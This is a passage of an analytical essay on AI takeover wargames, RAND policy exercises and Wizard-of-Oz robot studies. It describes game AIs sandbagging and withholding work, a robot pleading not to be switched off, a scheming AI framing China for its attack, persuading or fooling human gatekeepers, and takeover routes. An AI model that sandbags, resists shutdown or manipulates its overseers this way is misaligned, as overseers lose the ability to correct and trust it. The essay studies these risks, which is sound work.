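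In a third game the western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know this. Whenever the western governments tried to draw out its full abilities, it announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The players on its side assumed it was misaligned and were horrified. Afterwards the person playing the AI explained that the plan had been to ensure a smooth transition to a world with artificial general intelligence.

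In these three games, misaligned AIs withheld work because they feared their successors, one aligned AI did so because it distrusted its bosses, and the other aligned AI was apparently trying to slow everything down for everybody's benefit. An overseer who could see only that the AI was withholding work could not have told these motives apart, so it is risky to infer an AI's goals from its cooperation. Human players provide quite good evidence for this, because the difficulty comes from what overseers can see and does not require the player to think like a machine.

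### Why a win rate is not a forecast

If the project did publish a tally, and the AI had taken over in ten games out of thirty, that would not establish a one-in-three chance of takeover in the real world, or even in a world that developed as *AI 2027* predicts. The organisers chose one of the main influences on the result when they wrote the table of goals.

If *g* stands for one of the goals on the table, the chance that the AI takes over in a game is

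P(takeover) = Σ P(*g*) × P(takeover given *g*)

where the sum runs over all the goals. The first term is the chance of drawing a goal, and the second is the chance that an AI with that goal ends up in control. Playing games can tell the organisers something about the second term. The first comes from the dice, and no number of games will improve it as an estimate of what real training produces.

In an example with invented numbers, the AI player rolls one six-sided die, and there are three possible goals. The aligned AI also has a small chance of taking over, since it might do what the distrustful American AI did and go further.

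| AI's goal (invented example) | Chance of takeover with this goal | Faces of the die, hopeful table | Faces of the die, gloomy table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve people's interests | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Follow the written rules but seek influence | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Put its own survival first | 80% | 1 | 3 |

With the hopeful table, the chance of a takeover is

(3/6 × 10%) + (2/6 × 40%) + (1/6 × 80%) ≈ 32%

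With the gloomy table, it is

(1/6 × 10%) + (2/6 × 40%) + (3/6 × 80%) = 55%

Relabelling two faces of a die would take the AI from losing most games to winning most of them, even if the players, their skill and the rulings stayed the same.

The second term can vary just as much. Suppose the organisers keep the gloomy table but decide AIs are less persuasive than they had assumed, which halves the chance of takeover for the two more dangerous goals, to 20% and 40%. The total falls to about 28%, slightly below the figure for the hopeful table. Anyone who saw only that the AI won about three games in ten could not tell whether the organisers expected mostly friendly AIs with great powers or mostly dangerous AIs with modest ones, and the two cases would call for quite different policies.

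Mowshowitz did an informal version of this calculation when he said that his game had ended well only because of the roll. He kept his view of what the humans would do, replaced the AI's goal with one he considered more likely, and reached the opposite ending. If the organisers published the goal table and the results for each goal, readers could do the same using their own estimates of which goals are likely, perhaps drawn from research on real models.

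Even then the numbers would be rough. If an AI that put its own survival first had appeared in five of thirty games and won four, the 95% interval for its chance of winning would run from about 28% to 99%, by the same method as for the box games. The separate results would be more useful for finding which goals cause trouble for which human strategies than for estimating the probability of takeover.

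To tally wins, the organisers would also need to define winning. According to the description of the podcast episode *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), in which Kokotajlo was the guest, many of the games end with one person taking over the world. An obedient AI might make that possible, and the organisers would have to decide whether it counts as a win for the humans when the AI has followed its instructions but nearly everyone has lost.

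80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. That is his judgement about the world, and a count of game outcomes would add little to it. Early games informed his team's forecast, *AI 2027*, and the exercise now takes its starting position and pace of progress from that forecast, so a game that ends much as the forecast does is only weak confirmation of it.

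### What the facilitator has to assume

The facilitator of a military wargame can often consult a model of how far a missile flies or how long a bridge takes to repair, but there is no such model for deciding whether a superintelligence can hide from every government on Earth. One player of the AI Futures Project's exercise wished that it could respond accurately to people's creative strategies instead of relying on whatever the game master had time to decide on the spot. Defenders of AI wargames have conceded that they are far more speculative than military ones. They value the games for producing concrete situations that people can compare with their assumptions to discover what they had left out.

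In the Washington game described in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, the players who unplugged the world's servers also disabled every other AI that might have competed with the one in hiding. The players could learn about this drawback of a global shutdown without relying on their own judgment that they had lost. The author does not think it is obvious whether those other AIs would have helped.

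A facilitator can rule only on moves that somebody makes. One reader of *AI 2027* complained that in the ending where humans rein in Agent-4, a misaligned AI, it does too little to stop them. It could have planted a backdoor in the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked damaging facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. An organiser called this the best objection the team had received so far and said that none of this had happened in the wargames, "perhaps" because the players lacked imagination. He or she also thought that some of the moves were riskier for the AI than they looked. That may be right, but a reader thought of these moves when the people playing the AI had not, and they are fairly ordinary ideas for a spy or a disgruntled administrator.

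The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* later explored this point in writing. It keeps the timeline of *AI 2027* but changes how Agent-4 behaves, on the assumption that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight", and gives AI's powers of persuasion a larger role. Most of what follows is very different from *AI 2027*.

The games seem to depend most on what they assume about persuasion. In an AI-box experiment, the person playing the AI has to actually persuade the gatekeeper. No player can be superhumanly persuasive, so in a wargame the organisers have to decide what an AI's arguments would achieve. Mowshowitz noticed that the point at which AIs became superhuman persuaders had a big effect on how events unfolded. He thinks it is obvious that AIs could become this persuasive, since one could start by imitating the best human persuaders, read every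 signal from its listener and rehearse the conversation in advance. Some people he met at the same conference thought humans were already close to the limit, and he says he could not convince them otherwise. If they had been running the game, it might have gone very differently.

The player of "Optimal China" concluded that AIs could take over by persuasion well before their skill became superhuman. Past a certain level of capability, everyone with any power needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the advisers can exploit every disagreement among the people they advise. Even an obedient AI can become dangerous if it influences humans to rewrite its specification to match its own values. This mechanism is plausible and doesn't require the kind of clever trick people imagine when they hear about the box experiments. But the player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the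 games, and how quickly they could take over this way depends on how persuasive they are.

A single player also has to represent what may be millions of running copies of the AI. In "Optimal China" the AI player had AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. One reader of the account thought this still simplified too much, because an AI's goals will come largely from its instructions and the software around it. Even identical models would then pursue thousands or millions of separate goals with equal ability, and a game with one to four factions leaves most of that out.

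An organiser replied that the number of goals matters less than who controls the computers. In that game, OpenAI's data centres ran about 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. These AIs had instructions designed to make them work together. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble and issue warnings. The organisers also varied public access to the best models, allowing it in one phase and not in another. The public's AIs did not change the result, though the organiser thought they might have if there had been a pause.

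The reply is convincing about resources but less so about unity, because it depends on the assumption that copies with similar instructions would stay on the same side under pressure. OpenAI's agents did collaborate before their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which gives the assumption some support, but keeping a few agents united for one operation is easier than keeping half the world's AIs united through a war. A misaligned AI whose copies inform on one another would have a much harder time than the AI played in the wargame.

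The opening date narrows the humans' choices. The AI Futures Project starts the game in April 2027 because it considers this the last moment in its scenario that is anywhere close to a robust prediction. It expects no major government intervention before a company automates the work of a research engineer, and it doubts that any company's security will be good enough to stop Chinese theft in the near future. After that point, it expects governments to consider extreme moves, which are the part worth playing. This starting date is sensible for a four-hour game, but it gives the players no chance to prevent the race and the theft that came before.

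"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, and the player who described the game thought that China had too little time. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal from the beginning, and he wanted to try again. Both could be right, and repeating the game a few times with an earlier start would help to separate the two explanations. The project already varies the default arrival year of superintelligence across its written scenarios because, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, the team is uncertain about timing. He also said that he might regret having nothing important happen in *AI 2040* until the US and China reach a deal, since serious domestic regulation would probably make a deal easier to get. Players who start nine months before superintelligence have very little time to pass such regulation.

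## Policy exercises in which the AI is part of the scenario

Governments in Intelligence Rising have more time to regulate than the players of "Optimal China" had, because each turn represents two years and the story starts from roughly present-day technology. The game also has no AI player. Four teams act as governments and companies, while the rules and the facilitator determine what their AI systems do. In RAND's exercises for officials, the organisers script the AI's behaviour in advance.

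Neither exercise can show what an AI would choose, because nobody makes choices on its behalf. Both can still provide decent evidence of how people would respond. An official facing a cyberattack has to decide whom to blame and what to switch off, whether a player, a die roll or a written briefing determined the attack. A script also makes sessions easier to compare, because every group faces the same AI and differences between groups cannot come from one AI player being bolder than another.

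### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried the game in 2017 as an unstructured role-play and gave it fixed rules in 2019. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. In each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of. Because of this limit, a president with many problems to handle has to neglect some of them. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. Teams can also keep actions or research secret, and the facilitator resolves these in private.

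Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the top of the tree, teams can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, AI products have harmful side effects, which lower a global stability score unless someone deals with them.

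A die roll determines whether a transformative system is safe. Teams can prepare by researching safety, and the facilitator has some discretion over how safe a system is, which the game's facilitators have not all used in the same way. Each team that deploys a system rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. If each system independently has a chance *s* of being safe, and *n* teams deploy one, then

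P(all systems are safe) = *s*ⁿ

If each deployment has an 80% chance of being safe (an invented value for *s*), the chance that three are all safe is only about 51%. Several teams often reached the top of the tree on the final turn, so the rules alone made a close race dangerous. Even when the US and China had agreed to go slowly and nobody had cheated, the ending typically still depended on dice.

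This die determines the outcome directly, so the AI never hides its aims or bargains with anyone. The AI Futures Project's dice, by contrast, only set the AI's goals.

### What happened again and again

Three facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied heavily on the facilitators' memories to find recurring patterns. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, but has forms for only 17 games. Alexander Saeri, the only author who had not run any of the games, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms from their own games. The three facilitators then answered the same questions separately and worked together to sort their answers into groups.

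The three facilitators answered separately, so none could steer the others at that stage. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. The method also produced phrases such as "in quite a few games" instead of counts. Facilitators wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. More than a third of the games had neither a report nor a form, even if no game had both.

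Many of the patterns owe something to the rules, as a comparison of the two shows.

| What tended to happen | What in the rules encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could respond, and global stability fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | The designers made companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early |
| Teams spied on and hacked one another, and a late theft could overturn the game | Teams can act in secret, and states can win by accumulating "cyber power" |
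| China took control of its AI companies more easily than the US did | An American team that tries this faces extra checks, representing opposition in Congress or the courts |
| Changes of president disrupted American policy | The American team faces an election, decided partly by dice, every two turns |
| Few games produced a treaty to slow AI or develop it jointly, and usually at least one party broke it | The facilitator may privately ask each party whether it wants to cheat |
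| No team delayed deploying transformative AI because of safety fears | No obvious rule; the facilitator offered a delay in almost every game |

Such rules may well be realistic, since American presidents do face elections and companies do move faster than legislators. But these patterns depend on the designers' choices, just as the AI's win rate does in the AI Futures Project's game.

The refusal to delay is harder to explain away, because the players representing companies should, if anything, have been readier to wait than real executives. Many came from backgrounds where people worry about AI risk, and they spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. Players did sometimes agree to pause before anyone had reached the top of the tree, and those games tended to go better.

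The approaching end of the game may have mattered, though. A team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit, and after four or five hours most people want to see how the story ends. A real company, by contrast, will normally still be operating after delaying a launch by six months. Facilitators could test this explanation by not telling players which turn is last.

### Right about the pace, wrong about the companies

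Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be quicker than they had assumed. The shorter timeline also kept the world's politics familiar. By 2024 the designers had found, "to our chagrin", that the game's timeline was closer to reality than their own estimates.

The game's designers did worse at predicting which companies would lead. The company teams represented only large firms, and start-ups appeared as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to develop many of the most innovative systems. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. The game included a boom in AI products, but the designers did not foresee the launch of ChatGPT specifically.

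This comparison tests what the designers put into the game, and they graded it themselves. They chose the pace of AI progress for teaching purposes, and it happened to be right at a time when professional forecasters were also underestimating AI. Neither the success nor the failure resulted from the players' decisions, so the comparison doesn't show whether people in the games behave as they would in office, which is the main thing an exercise without an AI player could establish.

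### An attack without a culprit

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise takes two hours. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. They first learn of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

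RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. RAND reports that in every run, the preferred response depended on who participants thought was behind the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

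Because the exercise hid the culprit, participants were bound to ask for better ways of identifying attackers. The conflict between their responses is more informative, because they had to discover it themselves and it would arise in any real attack with the same suspects. A scheming AI could also exploit this conflict by making its attack look Chinese, which might provoke the US into a confrontation that ruled out the cooperation needed to contain the AI. Someone playing the AI might have thought of this, but RAND's exercise had no such player.

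Participants identified some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised. They were much less sure how to fight the AI itself. Their suggestions for a counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In two runs, they could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

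Many participants thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, mostly because the organisers had let the agents spread so far by the second turn. The organisers also made the agents silent, and participants responded by asking for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology so that somebody could communicate with it. A person playing the AI would have been most useful for testing whether officials would believe an AI that explained itself, or make a deal with it, which the exercise could not show.

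The four groups had quite different members. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had nine junior analysts among its 12 members. RAND often notes how many groups raised an issue but does not compare the officials' answers with the analysts'. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which made the runs somewhat less comparable.

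Robot Insurgency belongs to a much larger series. Girven, writing for RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and said the goal was to prepare for events rather than predict them. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations on its page. In Viral Uplift, which RAND reported on in April 2026, 119 people in ten exercises dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion drive to build artificial general intelligence and an American company claims to have built it already. Participants wanted a credible way to verify technical claims.

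In all three scenarios, participants asked for whatever would have resolved the uncertainty the organisers had created. These requests are reasonable, but they do not show that the capability would change anyone's decision. RAND has suggested that players in future runs of Robot Insurgency might be able to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would test whether faster attribution leads to better decisions, provided the rest of the scenario stayed the same.

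### European cabinets and AI companies

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared. Anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the leverage it had through FlowGPT's developer.

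FlowGPT had no aims of its own, so the exercise concerned misuse rather than alignment failure. But a government would have to deal with an alignment failure through many of the same institutions, and the sessions exposed weaknesses in them. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a routine problem. They had to rely on the developer's assessment of its model's risks. Restraining the developer also meant admitting a mistake and turning against a company the state had promoted. A government might be just as reluctant to hear that its national champion had built a scheming model.

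The European officials wanted their governments to be able to evaluate AI models independently. Participants in Robot Insurgency had asked for something similar, a way to analyse AI systems quickly, and had noted that most of the expertise was in private companies. Officials and analysts in four countries reached these similar conclusions from different scenarios, which gives the conclusions some support. That support is weaker because both sets of exercises used a method developed at RAND.

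Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold exercises on a range of scenarios, which it said are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

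Curi gives no results from these exercises but describes some of the planners' assumptions. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly and to have difficulty doing so, partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. These executives, who deal with the real government, expect it to be slow and reactive, like the governments in Intelligence Rising.

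Executives who play themselves do not have to guess how an executive would think, but they have an obvious interest in the conclusions. An exercise about political fallout could also teach a company more about surviving a catastrophe than about preventing one.

### Who runs the games, and who plays

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. A facilitator who expects the losing side in a race to start a war will probably find such an attack plausible when a player proposes one, and may later remember it as a recurring pattern. All three became more worried about military conflict over AI as they ran more games. This may be partly because they learned from the games and partly because they had heard their own rulings for four years.

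The facilitators recommend that other teams design and run similar games so that everyone can compare results. Those games would be more useful than another 43 run by the same people. RAND divides the work somewhat more, with dedicated notetakers and analysts who review the notes afterwards, but its researchers still write the scenarios and the reports.

Most players of Intelligence Rising found the game through word of mouth. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. Expertise makes players' moves more realistic, but people who have chosen to work on AI risk are not typical of those who run governments and companies.

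The effect of this bias depends on the finding. In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that this could reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain influence, so the result gives little reason to expect such a champion in real life. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more worrying given their background, because it goes against what they presumably believed.

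Players also had trouble portraying people unlike themselves. Most came from Europe or the US and were more comfortable acting as Western governments and companies than as Chinese ones, though the facilitators doubt that confident portrayals were necessarily accurate. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the US, eight entirely online and none in China. Players on the Chinese side usually treated the state and its technology company as a single actor, although nobody had told them to.

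The choice of players may have influenced one of the study's more striking conclusions, that China is typically more responsible and predictable than the US about catastrophic risk. The people playing China were mostly Westerners with an interest in AI safety, and the rules never made them face an election. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. In the games, a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted international agreements and tended "to end badly for the world", but how badly depended on how the players portrayed the new president. The result may reflect their image of Republicans as much as what a Republican administration would do.

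RAND reduced this problem by inviting people who had held senior government posts, some of whom played roles they knew from experience. But it asked them to represent the interests of a post, not to imitate anyone who had held it, so their discussions are better evidence of what experienced officials would advise than of what a particular administration would do. Also, nobody in Robot Insurgency played the president, who would have to decide whether to take the advice.

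## Wizard-of-Oz studies: participants who believe the machine is real

Unlike the officials in RAND's exercises, who knew that no machines had attacked Los Angeles, participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study do not know that a hidden person, the wizard, is operating the machine in front of them. Researchers have used the method to study how people respond to a robot that begs not to be switched off, one that leads them the wrong way out of a smoky building, and one that asks to be let through a locked door.

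None of these robots had aims of its own, so the studies, like the policy exercises, are evidence only about the people around an AI. They are better evidence about those people than any of the wargames.

### Staging the illusion

The cover story has to explain both the machine and the experimenter's absence. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, told students at a German university that they were helping to test a new algorithm for a talking robot. The experimenter said that nobody would be able to see or hear the session, then left, supposedly to check that data was reaching a powerful computer one floor up. Participants were to ring a bell when they finished a task. In fact the experimenter was running the conversation from another room. Two cameras recorded each participant, and the experimenter said they were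 there to catch the robot's mistakes.

A script limits what the operator may do. Horstmann's team wrote the robot's lines in advance and loaded them into its control software. During a session, the operator listened to the participant and picked the line that fitted. An operator working this way cannot argue with participants or console them, and two participants who give the same answer should hear the same reply.

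Afterwards, the experimenters should ask participants whether they believed the machine was acting alone, and then debrief them by telling them the truth. Horstmann and colleagues debriefed everyone but do not report checking this belief, although they did ask participants to explain their decisions in their own words.

The Wizard-of-Oz method is older than its name, and Pettersson and Wik (2014) begin their list of examples in 1971. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) traces its use in human-computer interaction to Gould's dictation typewriter at IBM. Gould and Kelley both wanted to build a better machine. In many later robot experiments, the researchers want to learn about people, so they don't need to build the machine.

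Wizard-of-Oz studies had loose standards for a long time. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. About 91% of them restricted what the wizard could make the robot say or do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could understand. Two measured the wizard's errors, and about 5% reported any training for the wizard. Riek proposed guidelines for reporting such details.

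A wizard who understands everything is a poor model of a robot that mishears people. This matters less if the study represents an advanced AI, which might understand people just as well. Unmeasured wizard errors are a bigger problem, because a reader cannot tell whether participants were reacting to the script or to a mistake in following it.

### A robot that asked to stay on

Horstmann's experiment had usable data from 85 participants, nearly all of them students. Each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and kept to the task with the others. Then a voice on the loudspeaker said that saving the data would take a while and that they could switch off the robot if they liked.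 For about half the participants, chosen at random, the robot cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. The researchers assigned the plea at random, so it very probably caused the difference. The size of the effect is less certain. The method used earlier for the AI-box games gives a 95% interval from about 17% to 46% for the share of such students who would leave a pleading robot on.

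Participants who switched the robot off took longer if it had objected, averaging 10.0 seconds against 4.7. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to whether people switched it off, although Horstmann and colleagues had expected the plea to work best for the chatty robot. The group whose robot had been businesslike until it objected hesitated longest, at about 14 seconds. The researchers suspect that the plea clashed with the impression these people had already formed. However, times in that group varied widely, so a few very slow participants could account for much of the gap.

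Of the 14 people who left the robot on, eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and three said they had been free to choose. Some gave more than one reason.

A scheming AI could easily try the same plea. But these students had no particular reason to switch the robot off, and leaving it on did no harm, while an engineer who had just learned that a system was dangerous would have a strong reason to shut it down. On the other hand, Nao made one short appeal and offered nothing in return, whereas the person playing the AI in an AI-box game has hours to make promises. The wording of the choice may also have mattered, since participants on average rated the announcement about halfway between a request and a free choice. Some of the 30 who ignored the plea may therefore have thought they were doing what the experimenter wanted.

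### Following a faulty robot through smoke

*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech, 2016) describes an experiment in which 42 volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. On some trips it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. On others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While each volunteer was reading, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now lit up, was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had come in by.

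*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. Another 16 volunteers saw worse failures. Across both groups, *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) counts 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail as having followed it or stood by it, along with all 13 who had not. Robinette's tally in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) differs by one person, with 37 people following the robot, two waiting beside it and three leaving by the marked exit. Some people obeyed when the robot directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

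The same researchers had earlier asked people online to imagine an emergency. Participants steered a character through an on-screen maze and were told to act as if they had 30 seconds to get out alive. After the robot had guided them badly once, the share who chose to follow it fell by half. In a more lifelike version, the robot got lost on the way to a meeting before the emergency began, and again far fewer people trusted it afterwards. The researchers then staged that scenario in a real building, where they predicted the same result but found the opposite.

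This reversal is a strong reason to prefer hidden operation to open role-play, which psychologists disagree about as a way to predict behavior. The people at their screens responded sensibly to an unreliable guide, while the people in the corridor hardly deliberated. Many of those in the corridor said they had looked only at the robot and never noticed the exit sign. A wargame player deciding how an official would treat an AI adviser with a record of mistakes is in much the same position as the people at their screens. The player may well have the official stop listening, even though an official in a real crisis might keep following the advice.

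Factors other than belief could have contributed to the difference in results. The corridor study used a physical robot and smoke that people could smell, and most of its participants were college students, while the earlier participants were online workers.

Several participants in the corridor thought the fire was part of the experiment, and others saw the smoke but did not feel at immediate risk. Following the robot is harmless, and perhaps polite, for someone who thinks the fire is fake. Wagner et al. report that people followed it whether or not they found the experiment realistic. That could mean that realism matters little, or that hardly anybody was frightened enough for the study to test whether it matters.

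In a later review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner warns that laboratory results may not carry over to real emergencies, when people are tense, confused and inattentive. But people's willingness to follow a robot has held up in further trials. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm around 112 unsuspecting people, and about 95% let a robot lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The more surprising result, that a robot's earlier failures barely discouraged people from following it, still depends mainly on the 29 people in the first study.

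### A robot at the dormitory door

In the field study *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories on evenings in March 2016. The robot asked passing students to let it in. A hidden operator drove it and chose its words from a few stock phrases, including "Yes," "No" and "My name is Gaia." Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and less than a week earlier the university had emailed students about thieves who got in that way. The study included 108 people in 72 trials, some alone and some in groups.

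| What the robot did | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, carrying cookies for a fictional delivery company | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made the largest difference when people were alone. Many who met the plain robot said they could not work out what it was for, and the delivery box made its purpose clear. Refusals of the plain robot may therefore have had little to do with security. If security had been the main worry, people should have been much more willing to let the robot out than in, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A scheming AI trying to gain access would presumably also present a plausible errand.

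The result for groups bears on the proposal to guard an AI with several gatekeepers. If each person would open the door 19% of the time, and the two members of a pair decided independently, at least one of them would open it in about 34% of trials:

1 − (1 − 0.19)² ≈ 0.34

Groups, most of them pairs, admitted the plain robot in 71% of trials. Being in a group seems to have made people more willing to help. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members felt reassured by one another and kept their doubts to themselves. With only 14 groups and 16 individuals, the true gap could be much smaller. Requiring every gatekeeper to agree would also make entry harder than it was here, where any one person could hold the door open. Still, it is risky to assume that adding people adds independent judgement.

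In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those the robot got help. This is less alarming than it sounds because interviewers asked about concerns after the encounter, so some participants may not have thought of a bomb until then. People also hold doors for human strangers. The researchers cite a US government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

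Unlike Horstmann's, this experiment checked whether participants believed the robot was acting autonomously. Forty-nine thought it was, and 38, more than four in ten of those who answered, thought somebody was controlling it remotely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they were to help, but 61% of those who thought it was remotely controlled talked to the robot, compared with 33% of those who thought it was autonomous.

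A weak illusion may be good enough for a study of whether people will open a door, but it would be a more serious flaw in a study of persuasion, where researchers want to observe the conversation. Researchers also need to interpret participants' answers about belief carefully. One group said that the robot was not autonomous, then explained that they thought "a really smart program was controlling this thing."

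### What the operator adds

The robots differed in how much they did for themselves.

| Study | What the hidden person controlled | What the machine did itself | Operation by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-off, Horstmann and colleagues | Which prepared response came next | Spoke and moved as programmed | Partial |
| Evacuation, Robinette and colleagues | The robot's behaviour throughout | Nothing reported | Full |
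| Dormitory door, Booth and colleagues | Movement and choice of phrase | Turned text into speech; backed away when someone bumped it | Almost full |
| Voice-controlled vacuum cleaner, Porcheron and colleagues | Replies and the area to clean | Drove itself around that area | Partial |

The vacuum-cleaner study involved no danger or deception by the robot, but Porcheron and colleagues were unusually candid about the operator. They filmed their own sessions, in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a cleaning robot in a chemistry laboratory. The wizard sat in the same room with a laptop and a tablet and posed as an observer. When one participant told the robot to move forward and clean, the wizard had to find a prepared sentence, type "forward" into a gap in it, send it and then start the robot from the tablet. The participant waited more than four seconds for the six-word reply.

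The wizard also had to improvise. The team had not planned to accept "move" as a command, but one participant used it, the wizard allowed it, and from then on it worked for everybody. The researchers recorded such decisions on sticky notes to keep later sessions consistent, but did not always succeed. The wizard was supposed to answer a request to clean without a location by asking "Where should I clean?" When a participant announced a new area to clean, the hurried wizard instead replied that the robot did not understand. The participant tried again and got the right question.

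Small lapses like these hardly matter in a study of a vacuum cleaner, but they could determine the result of a study of a deceptive AI. A participant might read a long pause as evasion, or an inconsistent answer as a lie, when the researchers had planned no such lie. A wizard who knows what the researchers hope to find could also unintentionally give some participants warmer replies than others.

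A tight script limits this problem, but it also limits what the machine can do. Nobody could write out in advance everything an AI would need to say to deceive a suspicious engineer for an hour. If researchers let the wizard talk freely, the study becomes an AI-box game with a hidden player, and its result depends on how persuasive that player is. Comparing results from several wizards would show how much the individual matters, as would keeping the wizard ignorant of the hypothesis.

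The robot's novelty is another problem, and training the operator does not reduce it. One student let the delivery robot in only to share the video on Snapchat, and others asked it to repeat itself for the camera. None of Horstmann's participants had switched off a Nao before. People who work with an AI every day will not find it exciting, but they may rely on it, so it is hard to say whether familiarity would make them more or less cautious.

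### The ethics of deceiving participants

People cannot give fully informed consent to an experiment that depends on their not knowing what it is. Horstmann's students agreed in writing to take part in what they thought was a study of an algorithm. The evacuation volunteers did not know the smoke was coming. Booth's participants were on their way home and had not agreed to anything beforehand. The researchers interviewed them afterwards, running after those who had avoided the door, and let each decide whether to be included. One student froze when the robot spoke, then shouted for the security guard and ran to him. The guard, who knew about the study, let both the student and the robot in.

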